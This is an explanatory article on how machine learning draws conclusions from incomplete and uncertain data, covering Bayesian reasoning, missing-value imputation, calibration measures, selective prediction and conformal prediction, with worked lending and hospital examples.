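# Can machine learning reach reliable conclusions from incomplete and uncertain information, and can people verify them?

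## Drawing conclusions from incomplete and uncertain information

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such programs to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to judge whether a scan shows a tumour, and weather services to forecast rain. In each case the evidence is incomplete or unclear, because a loan file leaves out relevant facts, a scan is blurred, and nobody has measured the whole atmosphere. The programs therefore reach plausible conclusions, meaning ones that the evidence supports but does not guarantee, and that new evidence can overturn.

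### Deduction, induction and abduction

In *Probability Theory*, the physicist Jaynes (2003) described a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a jewellery shop with a broken window. A masked man climbs out of it with a bag of jewellery, and the policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest. Yet the man may own the shop. Perhaps he was walking home from a masquerade without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the glass, and he went in to protect his stock.

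Philosophers usually sort inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The policeman could deduce the theft only from a premise such as "everyone who climbs out of a shop window with jewellery is a thief", and the owner's story shows how that premise could be false. Induction rests on observed frequencies alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of inferring that Louise, a Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French because 96% of Flemish college students do. A policeman reasoning inductively would recall how often men in this position had turned out to be thieves. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. A burglary explains the alarm, the glass, the mask and the bag together, while the innocent story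 requires a party, a forgotten key and a badly timed truck. Doctors reason abductively when they choose the diagnosis that best explains a patient's symptoms.

A conclusion reached by induction or abduction can become unjustified when we learn more. Suppose Tim and Harry ended their friendship in a terrible row, and someone now sees them jogging together. We would naturally infer that they made up. That inference is no longer well supported once we learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle. By contrast, the conclusion of a valid deduction still follows no matter what premises are added.

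An inference that logic does not guarantee can still be reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. A particular weakness of abduction is that people rarely think of every possible explanation. If the true one is missing from their list, choosing the best of the rest means believing what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". A program has the same problem when it must assign one of ten diseases to a patient who has an eleventh.

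Jaynes compared the policeman's inference with a simpler one. Rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, so clouds at a quarter to ten make rain more plausible, though not certain. The policeman's inference has a weaker logical basis, since theft does not strictly imply masks or broken windows, yet his conclusion is almost irresistible. Part of its strength comes from what policemen already know. If every policeman met such a scene several times a night, and the man always proved innocent, policemen would soon learn to ignore it. The same evidence would then support a different conclusion, so nobody can judge the policeman's conclusion from the evidence in the street alone.

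### Plausible reasoning by machine

One line of AI research tried to copy how people reason. *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Collins, 1978) classifies the types of inference in about 60 answers that four people gave to everyday questions. It also analyses a geography lesson in which a student asked whether coffee grows in the Llanos, a savanna in Venezuela and Colombia. The tutor doubted it, because coffee needs dependable rain and savannas lack it. Then he remembered that the coffee region around São Paulo in Brazil also runs into savanna, and he concluded that he didn't know.

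Collins found that people also draw conclusions from gaps in their own knowledge. One person thought the Nile was longer than the Mekong because a childhood book on big rivers had included the Nile but not the Mekong. This reasoning follows the pattern "if it were true, I would know it". Collins listed conditions that strengthen such an inference, including how important the subject is and how much else the person knows about it. The same person then weakened his own argument by suggesting that the book might have reflected an American view of which rivers mattered.

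Collins and the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski turned these patterns into a formal system. *Toward a Formal Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Collins and Michalski, 1981) uses four relations between things (generalisation, specialisation, similarity and dissimilarity) to generate 64 kinds of one-step inference. *Extending a Model of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Burstein and Collins, 1991) illustrates the later version with flowers. Someone who believes that England has daffodils and roses can infer that Holland, with a similar climate, has them too, and that Java probably does not. The inference about Holland is more certain the more alike the two climates are and the more firmly the person believes that flowers depend on climate. A program trace on W3C's *Demo for plausible reasoning and argumentation* shows such a system working on the coffee question. It finds one argument against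 coffee, from rainfall, and one in favour, from the similarity to São Paulo, and concludes that the evidence is evenly mixed and no judgement is possible.

Burstein and Collins also gave five scientists, none of them geographers, a partly filled table of places and their climate, water supply, terrain and crops, and asked them to think aloud as they filled in the gaps. One had to guess the rainfall of Italy. He inferred little rain from the Mediterranean climate and more from the mountains. He took the moderate water supply as a sign of moderate rain, then realized that the water could come from rivers, as it does in Egypt. He settled on "light". The researchers studied the transcripts to identify the kinds of inference people make. A theory built this way describes how people reason but does not establish how often they are right.

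Logicians have studied conclusions that have to be withdrawn when new information contradicts them. Reiter (1980), in *A logic for default reasoning*, developed a logic for rules that hold unless something known contradicts them, and gave criteria for revising beliefs derived from such rules. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, continues this work without using probabilities. In one example, cephalopods usually have no external shell and Nancy is a cephalopod, so Nancy probably has no external shell. If we then learn that Nancy is a nautilus, we have to withdraw that conclusion, because nautiluses do have external shells.

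Combining plausible statements, unlike combining facts, can produce an implausible one, as another of Billington's examples shows. If one number is drawn at random from 1, 2 and 3, "it is not 1" and "it is not 2" are each likely, but both are true only if the number is 3, which is unlikely. The problem grows with the number of statements. Ten independent statements that are each 90% probable have only about a 35% chance of all being true. A person who finds every step of a long argument plausible has therefore not shown that its conclusion is plausible.

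Jaynes asked how an ideal reasoner, which he called a robot, should reason. The robot must represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, and its judgements must change in the direction common sense would suggest. It must also be consistent, which means that it reaches the same answer by every valid route, takes all relevant evidence into account, and assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same. Jaynes argued that only the rules of probability satisfy these conditions.

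The usual objection to this programme is practical. According to the W3C page, the statistics needed to calculate a probability are often unavailable, and people then rely on best guesses that differ from one person to the next. Even a robot that reasons with perfect consistency will compute a wrong probability from bad starting figures. But there is a strong case for using a machine. Jaynes imagined 10,000 observations bearing on 100 slightly different hypotheses, and judged that unaided common sense would be helpless there. For the same reason, people have trouble checking the machine's result.

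Machine learning uses past cases to make predictions about new ones. For example, a lender may want to predict whether a borrower will default, that is, fail to repay. Whether she defaults is the *outcome*, and each input variable, such as her income or whether she has missed a payment, is a *feature*. A *model* is a rule that turns features into a prediction, often a probability. The *training data* are past borrowers whose features and outcomes the lender knows. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those borrowers well. The model can then use a new applicant's features to predict her outcome. This prediction is an induction, and it is reliable only to the extent that new applicants resemble past borrowers. The method's advantage is that nobody has to write the rule by hand, but the resulting rule may be impossible to state briefly in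 words.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of borrowers default, and that 40% of those who default had missed a payment earlier, compared with 10% of those who repay. How likely is a borrower who has missed a payment to default?

Among 1,000 borrowers, 50 default and 950 repay. Twenty of the defaulters missed a payment (40% of 50), and so did 95 of the others (10% of 950). That makes 115 borrowers with a missed payment, of whom 20 default, or about 17%. Bayes's rule is the general form of this calculation. With $D$ for default and $M$ for a missed payment,

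$$P(D \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(M \mid D)\,P(D) + P(M \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.05}{0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

The missed payment more than triples the probability, but default remains unlikely. The starting figure, which plays the role of the policeman's past experience, matters as much as the evidence. If 20% of borrowers defaulted instead of 5%, the same missed payment would raise the probability to 50%.

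A single outcome cannot verify a probability. If the borrower repays, the estimated 17% chance of default was not wrong, because about 83% of the people it describes repay. A default would not have proved it right either. A cruder model that gives every borrower a 5% chance of default would look slightly better after this repayment, because it put the chance of repayment at 95% instead of 83%, even though it leaves out a relevant fact.

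A stated probability can be tested over many outcomes by checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This takes more cases than one might expect. If the 115 borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults will usually fall between 12 and 28. A model that gave each borrower a 12% chance of default would have predicted about 14 defaults, which is inside that range, so 115 borrowers are too few to tell the two models apart with any confidence.

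### Where the uncertainty enters

The calculation assumed that every number was known and accurate, but a real lender can't assume that. Sometimes an input is missing. If the lender has no payment record for an applicant, and its absence isn't evidence about her, the best estimate goes back to 5%. But an absence can be evidence, as it was for the reader of the river book.

An input can also be present but uncertain, because it is noisy or ambiguous. Suppose the records show 90% of the payments that borrowers missed, but clerical errors also add a missed payment for 5% of the borrowers who paid on time. A recorded missed payment then implies a 13% chance of default instead of 17%.

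Incomplete knowledge of the process is a separate problem, which remains even when the lender has complete and accurate information about the applicant. The lender estimated the 40% from past defaulters. If there were only 50 of them, the true share could easily be anywhere from 26% to 54%, and the answer for our borrower anywhere from 12% to 22%, even if the other figures were exact. The process may also have changed since then, for instance because a recession began.

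Each of these gaps has its own remedy: finding the missing record, improving record-keeping, or studying more borrowers. Some uncertainty may remain after all three, since two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when they treat it as chance in the process, and epistemic when it comes from not knowing the process.

### Reliable, verifiable, removable

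Any conclusion that a machine draws from incomplete and uncertain information raises three questions: is it reliable, can a person verify it, and could better information remove the remaining uncertainty?

A system's reliability is how often its answers are right over many cases, or how well its probabilities match what happens. Verifying a conclusion means establishing that it is correct by a check that doesn't rely on the system's own word. An unreliable system can give answers that are easy to verify. A program that guesses the factors of large numbers may be wrong nine times in ten, but anyone can catch every error by multiplying the factors together. Conversely, a lending model may have matched the observed default rates across tens of thousands of borrowers, while nobody can confirm that 17% is the right figure for a particular borrower. A loan officer who repeats the division of 20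 by 115 verifies the arithmetic, but doesn't learn whether the 40% was right or whether this borrower resembles the earlier ones.

More information reduces uncertainty on average, but not in every case. Before looking at the payment record, the lender could be 95% sure that our borrower would repay. Afterwards he can be only 83% sure, even though the record improved his estimate. For the 885 borrowers in the example with no missed payment, the record made him more certain, lowering the chance of default from 5% to about 3%.

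## Making predictions when some inputs are missing

Few loan files are complete. Applicants skip questions, offices lose records, and a bank that starts asking about rent in March has no rent figures from February. But most learning methods need a number for every feature, so model builders have to decide how to handle the gaps. The right choice depends on why the values are missing.

### Why values are missing

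In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three missingness mechanisms, or ways that data can come to be missing. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) explains them with a dataset that has everyone's age but only some people's income. Income is *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to age or income, for instance because the post office lost some of the forms. It is *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on the recorded data. For example, older people may be less willing to state their income, but among people of the same age, whether someone answers doesn't depend on what they earn. Income is *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when rich people are less willing to state their income.

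*Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) points out that the data alone can't settle whether values are missing at random. To check this for income, for example, we would have to compare the incomes of people who answered with those of people who didn't, and we don't have the second set.

Rubin wrote his definitions for estimating quantities such as average income, and they give no special role to an outcome that someone wants to predict. For prediction, it also matters whether a missing value is itself evidence about the outcome. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of predicting a severe brain injury from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Doctors find this out by asking, and a patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so patients with an empty field are more likely to have such an injury.

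In their data on 678 accident victims at a trauma centre in Bordeaux, a missing value predicted severe injury better than the recorded value did on its own. The feature was hypoxaemia, meaning that the patient needed extra oxygen. By the published counts, 18% of the patients with hypoxaemia had severe injuries, as did 18% of those without it. Among the 121 patients for whom nobody had recorded the answer, the share was 40%.

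### The best possible prediction

The missingness pattern $M$ is the record of which features are absent for a given case. If $X_{\text{obs}}$ stands for the features that are present and $Y$ for the outcome, the best possible prediction is

$$f^*(X_{\text{obs}}, M) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M],$$

the average outcome among all cases with the same observed values and the same gaps. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, this average is a probability. Statisticians call $f^*$ the Bayes predictor. No other rule that uses the same inputs has a smaller average squared error, and the error that remains is the Bayes risk.

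The formula contains a separate rule for each pattern of missing inputs. A lender with two features, income and payment record, needs one rule for applicants with both, one for those with only an income, one for those with only a payment record, and one for those with neither. Each extra feature doubles the number of patterns, so $d$ features allow $2^d$. Ten features allow 1,024 patterns, and 300 allow about $10^{90}$, far more than any dataset could contain. Even when few patterns are possible, some can have too little data. In Bordeaux, only three features were missing for any patient, which allows eight patterns, and one of these occurred in just two patients.

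Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020) showed in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* that the best prediction rule can be complicated when a feature is missing, even if the relation between features and outcome is simple. Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is roughly $e^{X_1}$. With both features present, the best rule is their sum. With $X_2$ missing, the best rule is $X_1 + e^{X_1}$, which is a steep curve.

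They also studied an easier case, in which the features follow a bell-shaped distribution within each pattern of missing values, so every rule is linear. With $d$ features, the rules together still have $2^{d-1}(d+2)$ coefficients. For 20 features that is about 11.5 million, compared with 21 when nothing is missing. Estimating them from $n$ training cases adds an error of order $2^d/n$, so each additional feature doubles the number of cases needed. A simpler approximation replaces each missing value with zero and adds a marker for each feature that is absent. It needs only $2d+1$ coefficients, but in general it does not converge to the Bayes predictor, however much data it gets.

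### Filling in the gaps first

The usual practice is *imputation*, which means replacing each missing value with a guess. The developers use the training data to work out a rule for guessing. The rule may be as simple as "use the average income", or it may estimate a person's income from her age and occupation. They fill in the training data by this rule and train a model on the completed table. When a new applicant's record has a gap, they fill it in by the same rule, without using the outcome, which isn't known yet, and give the completed record to the model. Some software can only complete a whole table at once and doesn't save its rule, so it can't be used for a single new applicant.

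A simple example from Josse and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Let a feature $X$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, let the outcome be $X^2$ plus noise, and let half of the values of $X$ be missing completely at random. Suppose we already have a perfect model for complete records, which predicts $X^2$. If $X$ is missing and we fill in its average, 1/2, the model predicts 1/4. But the best prediction is the average of $X^2$, and

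$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = \int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad (\mathbb{E}[X])^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

One remedy is *multiple imputation*, which means filling in the missing values in $X$ many times with plausible values, making a prediction from each completed version, and averaging the predictions. Josse and colleagues proved that this gives the Bayes predictor if the model for complete records is correct, the filled-in values come from the true distribution of the missing features given the observed ones, and whether a value is missing depends only on features that are never missing.

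A remedy that takes less work is to fill in the gaps before training as well as when making predictions. The training data then contain many records at exactly $X = 1/2$, with outcomes that average 1/3, so a flexible model trained on them will predict 1/3 at that point. The number 1/2 serves as a code for "missing", and any other constant would work as well. Josse and colleagues proved that this works for one incomplete feature that is missing at random, provided that the features are continuous and the learning method is universally consistent, meaning that it approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow without limit, whatever the data look like.

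In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021), Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues removed most of the restrictions. They proved that almost every smooth rule for filling in missing values leads to the Bayes predictor. The theorem covers any number of incomplete features and all three missingness mechanisms, including values missing not at random. It still requires continuous features and a universally consistent learning method.

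The proof is geometric. With three features, complete records can lie anywhere in three-dimensional space. A rule that fills in one feature from the other two places every record missing that feature on a surface. Records missing two features lie on a curve, and records missing all three lie at a single point. Two surfaces normally cross only along a curve, which contains a negligible share of the records. A record's position therefore nearly always shows which of its values were filled in, and a sufficiently flexible model can use a different prediction rule on each surface.

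Features with a few fixed values are different, because a guess may match a real value. Take the earlier lender, with 1,000 borrowers of whom 5% default, and suppose that the payment records of 200 are missing completely at random. We expect 10 of those 200 to default. Of the other 800, 708 have no missed payment, and 24 of them default. If the lender fills in the most common value, "no missed payment", the model treats the two groups as one, with 908 borrowers and 34 defaults, and predicts a 3.7% chance of default for each borrower. The correct figures are 5% for borrowers without a record and 3.4% for those with a clean one, and the model can't recover them however much data it has. Bertsimas and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited data, filling in missing values gives the best prediction for incomplete records only if the model can almost surely distinguish the guesses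 from the real values. For categories, they recommend treating "missing" as a separate category.

This advice was tested on 41 datasets with missing categories. Filling in the most common value clearly reduced accuracy when the outcomes were artificial, but made no significant difference with the real outcomes, which were available for 35 of the datasets. The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data, and in real tables of ordinary size other sources of error seem to matter more.

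### Good guesses and good predictions

To estimate average income, or how income relates to age, a statistician needs filled-in values that look like real ones, but values that are easy to tell apart from real ones may be better for predicting an outcome. In the lending example, filling in a missing record with "no missed payment" harms the prediction even though it is the most accurate single guess, right 88.5% of the time.

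Accurate guesses can also make the model's task harder. In the $X^2$ example, the model must predict about 1/4 at $X = 0.499$ and $0.501$ but jump to 1/3 at exactly $X = 1/2$, where the incomplete records are. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that when each gap is filled with the best estimate of the missing value, no continuous function of the completed data is optimal unless the best model for complete records is also optimal for the filled-in ones. Functions with jumps generally take more data to learn.

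The same paper's experiments are fairly reassuring about how much this matters in practice. They used simulated datasets with 50 features and 100,000 training cases, and deleted half of all values. Neural networks trained on the best possible guesses for the missing values came close to the Bayes predictor, although such networks can't produce jumps. Those guesses required knowing how the data arose, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Among the methods that didn't need this knowledge, the most accurate in every setting was a network that learned to fill in the gaps and predict at the same time. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) takes a similar approach and proves that it recovers the best classifier if the completed records have the same distribution regardless of which values were missing.

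Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when missing values are guessed more accurately. They took 19 real datasets, deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, and combined four ways of filling in the gaps with three kinds of model. They scored both the guesses and the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation they explain. Raising the $R^2$ of the guesses by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, going from the worst guesses to the best raised the $R^2$ of the predictions by about 0.0075. Values missing completely at random are the easiest to guess, so this experiment favoured careful guessing. When they made the gaps depend on the missing values, the benefit was even smaller.

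A newer experiment on housing data, in *Hybrid Methods for Robust Tabular Data Imputation* (2026), is consistent with these findings. When values were missing completely at random, methods based on decision trees reconstructed them best, but filling in the median led to the best predictions at most rates of missingness. When values were missing at random and more than half were missing, one of the tree-based methods gave the best predictions.

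### Marking what is missing

If a model benefits from telling guesses and real values apart, developers can add a *missing indicator*, a feature that equals 1 where a value is absent and 0 where it is present. An indicator is clearly useful when the gaps are evidence about the outcome, as in Bordeaux. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that indicators usually helped even when they had deleted values completely at random, so that the gaps carried no information about the outcome.

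To find out why, they shuffled the indicators within each record. This preserved the number of missing values but not which features they belonged to. Predictions got worse than with no indicators at all, except with XGBoost, where nothing changed. The benefit must therefore come from marking which particular values are guesses. The researchers suggest that an indicator works as a switch that lets a model jump from 1/4 to 1/3 without learning a jump at a single point.

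Indicators don't help every model, however. On the Bordeaux data, Catoire and colleagues compared three ways of predicting severe injury using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). Training a separate model for each missingness pattern scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. The researchers attribute the last result to their simple model, which could not adjust the weight of one feature according to whether another was missing.

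Since 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, predicting a 21.7% risk for everyone, without using any features, would have scored about 0.170. Only the separate models did better, and by less than the margin of error. They also did badly where data were scarce. For the 15 patients missing data on both hypoxaemia and clotting disorders, they scored 0.343, compared with 0.236 for multiple imputation.

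### When the reasons for missing values change

All the theorems above assume that values go missing in use for the same reasons as in the training data. Those reasons can strongly affect how accurate predictions are, as an example from Bertsimas and colleagues shows. A feature $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome $Y$ always equals $X$. If $X$ is missing exactly when it is 1, prediction is perfect because a gap means 1, although missingness that depends on the missing value is the kind statisticians usually find hardest to handle. If half of the values are instead missing completely at random, the best prediction for a gap is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. Gaps make up half the cases, so the average squared error is 1/8.

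Now suppose we train a model on data where $X$ is missing exactly when it is 1, and then use it on data where $X$ is missing exactly when it is 0. The model still predicts 1 whenever $X$ is missing. This is now always wrong, so its average squared error is 1/2. Predicting 1/2 for everyone, without using $X$, would have an error of only 1/4. The table gives the average squared error of two rules that both copy $X$ whenever it is present.

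| Prediction when X is missing | X missing when it is 1 | Half missing at random | X missing when it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Testing the model on more data from the original source would not have revealed the problem, because the model makes no errors there. Monitoring the share of missing values would not have revealed it either, because that share is one half in all three columns. The table also assumes the more favorable case, in which the model learned to copy $X$ when it is present. Every value of $X$ present in the training data was 0, so the model might instead have learned to predict 0 whenever $X$ is present, and it would then be wrong every time after the switch.

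The reasons values are missing can change over time or differ between hospitals. Josse and colleagues mention a study that finds certain measurements useful and advises doctors to take them from then on, which removes the gaps the model learned from. Catoire and colleagues note that staff may skip an oxygen reading when a patient looks well. At a hospital where that is the main reason for gaps, a missing reading would suggest that the patient is well. In Bordeaux it was a bad sign, so a model trained there would adjust its estimates in the wrong direction at such a hospital.

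Developers can train a model to approximate either the Bayes predictor, which uses the missingness pattern, or $P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$, the probability of the outcome given the observed values alone, which leads to the 1/2 in the table's second row. Using the pattern gives more accurate predictions as long as the missingness mechanism stays the same, which the training data don't verify. Developers can learn to use the pattern from incomplete data under any mechanism. Ignoring the pattern protects against a change in the mechanism, but developers then need to know how $X$ and $Y$ are related for everyone, including the people whose $X$ is missing. This generally requires an assumption such as "missing at random", which they can't test.

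Developers sometimes have unlabelled records from the new setting before they use the model there. According to *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a change in missingness can then amount to covariate shift, provided the records show where the gaps are. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, and statisticians have standard corrections for it. The binary example is not covariate shift, because a gap means 1 before the change and 0 after it.

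Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, developed a method for settings that developers can't inspect in advance. During training, their program deletes additional values at random. It penalises the model for wrong predictions on the thinned-out records, and also for departing from any confident prediction that it made before the deletion. They tested it on ten public datasets with 0%, 15% or 30% of values missing, varying the rate separately for training and testing. Their measure was AUC, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. These are the average scores for values missing at random:

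| Method | Missing in training | None missing in test | 15% missing in test | 30% missing in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0% | 91.2 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| XGBoost | 15% | 90.3 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| MIRRAMS | 0% | 91.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| MIRRAMS | 15% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

XGBoost lost 16 points when it was trained on complete data and tested on records with 30% of the values missing, while MIRRAMS lost four. But XGBoost recovered 11 of its 16 points when just 15% of its training values were missing. Most of the loss came from never having trained on missing values, and a developer can avoid much of it by deleting some values before training. Lee and colleagues changed how many values were missing but kept the type of mechanism the same within each comparison, so we can learn little from their results about a reversal like the one in the binary example.

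A change in missingness can also lead developers to choose the wrong method, because the one that performs best on their validation data may not perform best in use. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) isolates this problem by training every method on complete data and varying only the gaps in the validation and test data.

The newest models for tables may need no training on the lender's data. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that a tabular foundation model trains once, on millions of synthetic datasets. It then takes a new table of past cases as input and predicts the outcomes of further rows directly. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) tested TabPFN, one of the best known of these models, on incomplete tables without filling in the gaps, and compared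 it with PFN-Flow, the paper's own method for missing data. The two were about equally accurate on most datasets, including those with more than 10% of values missing. However, all of these values were missing completely at random. Under that mechanism, the pattern of missing values carries no information and a change in it does the least harm.

There is less evidence on harder conditions, and it is less favourable. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) observes that tabular foundation models typically assume conventional missingness patterns, and cites earlier work in which errors in some rows of a table also distorted TabPFN's predictions for the clean rows. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabFSBench, a 2025 benchmark for changes in the features themselves, found an earlier version, TabPFN v2, of limited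 use under such changes.

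## Measuring confidence and putting a guarantee on it

Even a model that handles missing inputs well will make some wrong predictions, so its users need to know how much confidence each one deserves. Models usually express confidence as a probability, such as a 17% chance of default, or as a range, such as a hospital stay of four to ten days. Developers can compare both with what happens. They can also guarantee in advance how often the ranges will contain the true value, provided that new cases resemble the ones they used for testing.

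### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities $\hat p$ match the observed frequencies:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the model states.}$$

The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts the $n$ cases into bins with similar stated probabilities. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ cases, she compares the average stated probability $\bar p_b$ with the share of cases $\bar y_b$ in which the event happened, and then averages the gaps:

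$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert.$$

The formula for the Brier score uses each case's stated probability $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the same measure as the AUC in the missing-data experiments above, but on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. It is the chance that a random case in which the event happened was rated above a random case in which it didn't, with ties counting half, so it depends only on how the cases are ranked.

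Of the earlier 1,000 borrowers, 115 had missed a payment, and 20 of those defaulted. Of the other 885, 30 defaulted. The table compares three forecasters, with one bin for each probability a forecaster assigns.

| Forecaster | Stated risk, missed payment | Stated risk, no missed payment | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| Payment record | 17.4% | 3.4% | 0 | 0.0455 | 0.65 |
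| Exaggerated | 60% | 1% | 0.070 | 0.0669 | 0.65 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the borrowers do default, but it can't tell borrowers apart. The exaggerated forecaster ranks borrowers just as well as the payment-record forecaster, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Only the Brier score penalises both faults, though it gives the base-rate and payment-record forecasters nearly the same score. Default is rare and hard to predict, so most of the squared error is unavoidable.

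To see the difference in money, suppose the lender earns €100 from each borrower who repays and loses €1,000 on each one who defaults. With the base-rate forecast, lending to everyone looks profitable, so he does and makes €45,000, as the forecast implies. With the payment record, he turns away the 115 borrowers who missed a payment and makes €55,500, again as the forecast implies. The exaggerated forecast leads to the same decisions and the same €55,500, but it makes him expect almost €79,000. If a default cost only €200, the exaggerated forecast would also lead to a bad decision, because he would turn away 115 borrowers who together would have earned him €5,500.

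Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that a person who knows only a calibrated model's output does best on average by treating its stated probabilities as the true ones. The person can also work out the average payoff beforehand. Both results hold on average, not in every case, and a calibrated model can still be uninformative.

The ECE is a rather unreliable measure because it depends on the choice of bins. If the tester puts all 1,000 borrowers into one bin, the exaggerated forecaster's average stated risk is 7.8%, against a default rate of 5%. Its ECE falls from 0.070 to 0.028 because its overstatement for one group partly cancels its understatement for the other. Very narrow bins contain so few cases that chance creates gaps between predictions and outcomes even for a perfectly calibrated model. Simeone notes that no choice of bins avoids both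 problems, and recommends plotting the running total of the differences between predictions and outcomes, which needs no bins.

Developers can often reduce miscalibration by adjusting the stated probabilities with a few parameters fitted on held-out cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual adjustments keep the cases in the same order. They could bring the 60% down towards 17%, but they couldn't improve the base-rate forecaster.

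### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies this idea to identifying molecules from mass spectra and points out that the system can keep a rejected prediction as a low-confidence suggestion for an expert.

If a system gives $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers to $N$ questions, then

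$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Researchers usually call the answer rate "coverage", a word they also use for how often a range contains the true value. Raising the threshold normally lowers both the answer rate and the risk. A lender who predicts that everyone will repay is wrong for 5% of borrowers. If he makes that prediction only for borrowers with no missed payment, he answers in 88.5% of cases and is wrong in 3.4% of those.

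Whether this is an improvement depends on what an error costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score in which a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining counts as zero. The average score is then

$$U_\tau = \text{answer rate} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau).$$

With $\tau = 0.96$, an error subtracts 24 times as many points as a correct answer adds. The lender who answers for everyone scores $-0.01$, and the one who abstains on borrowers with missed payments scores about $+0.005$.

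If the system is calibrated and has confidence $p$ in its answer, answering earns $p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$ on average, so it should answer exactly when $p$ is above $\tau$. An overconfident system will answer too often under this rule. At $\tau = 0.98$, the exaggerated forecaster would answer for borrowers with no missed payment, because it is 99% confident that they will repay, although only 96.6% do. The developers could still find a good threshold by testing several on past cases, because its ranking of borrowers is sound. No threshold helps the base-rate forecaster, because it has the same confidence in every case and so must answer all of them or none.

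It is difficult to compare selective systems by a single number. One common measure averages accuracy over all answer rates, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that this favours models that were already accurate before abstaining. Another measure, the AUROC of the confidence scores, shows how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It removes that advantage, but a higher AUROC doesn't always mean more accurate answers. Strict confidence thresholds also leave few answers for estimating the error rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 answers. A system that made no errors in 20 answers could easily have a true error rate above 10%.

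### Split conformal prediction

Testing several thresholds on past cases doesn't guarantee how the chosen one will perform on new cases. *Conformal prediction* provides a guarantee for new cases, with any model, by widening each prediction into a range. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay, and wants ranges that contain the true length of stay 90% of the time. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows.

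1. Set aside 99 past patients whom the developers did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Predict each one's stay, and record the error score, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus the cut-off.

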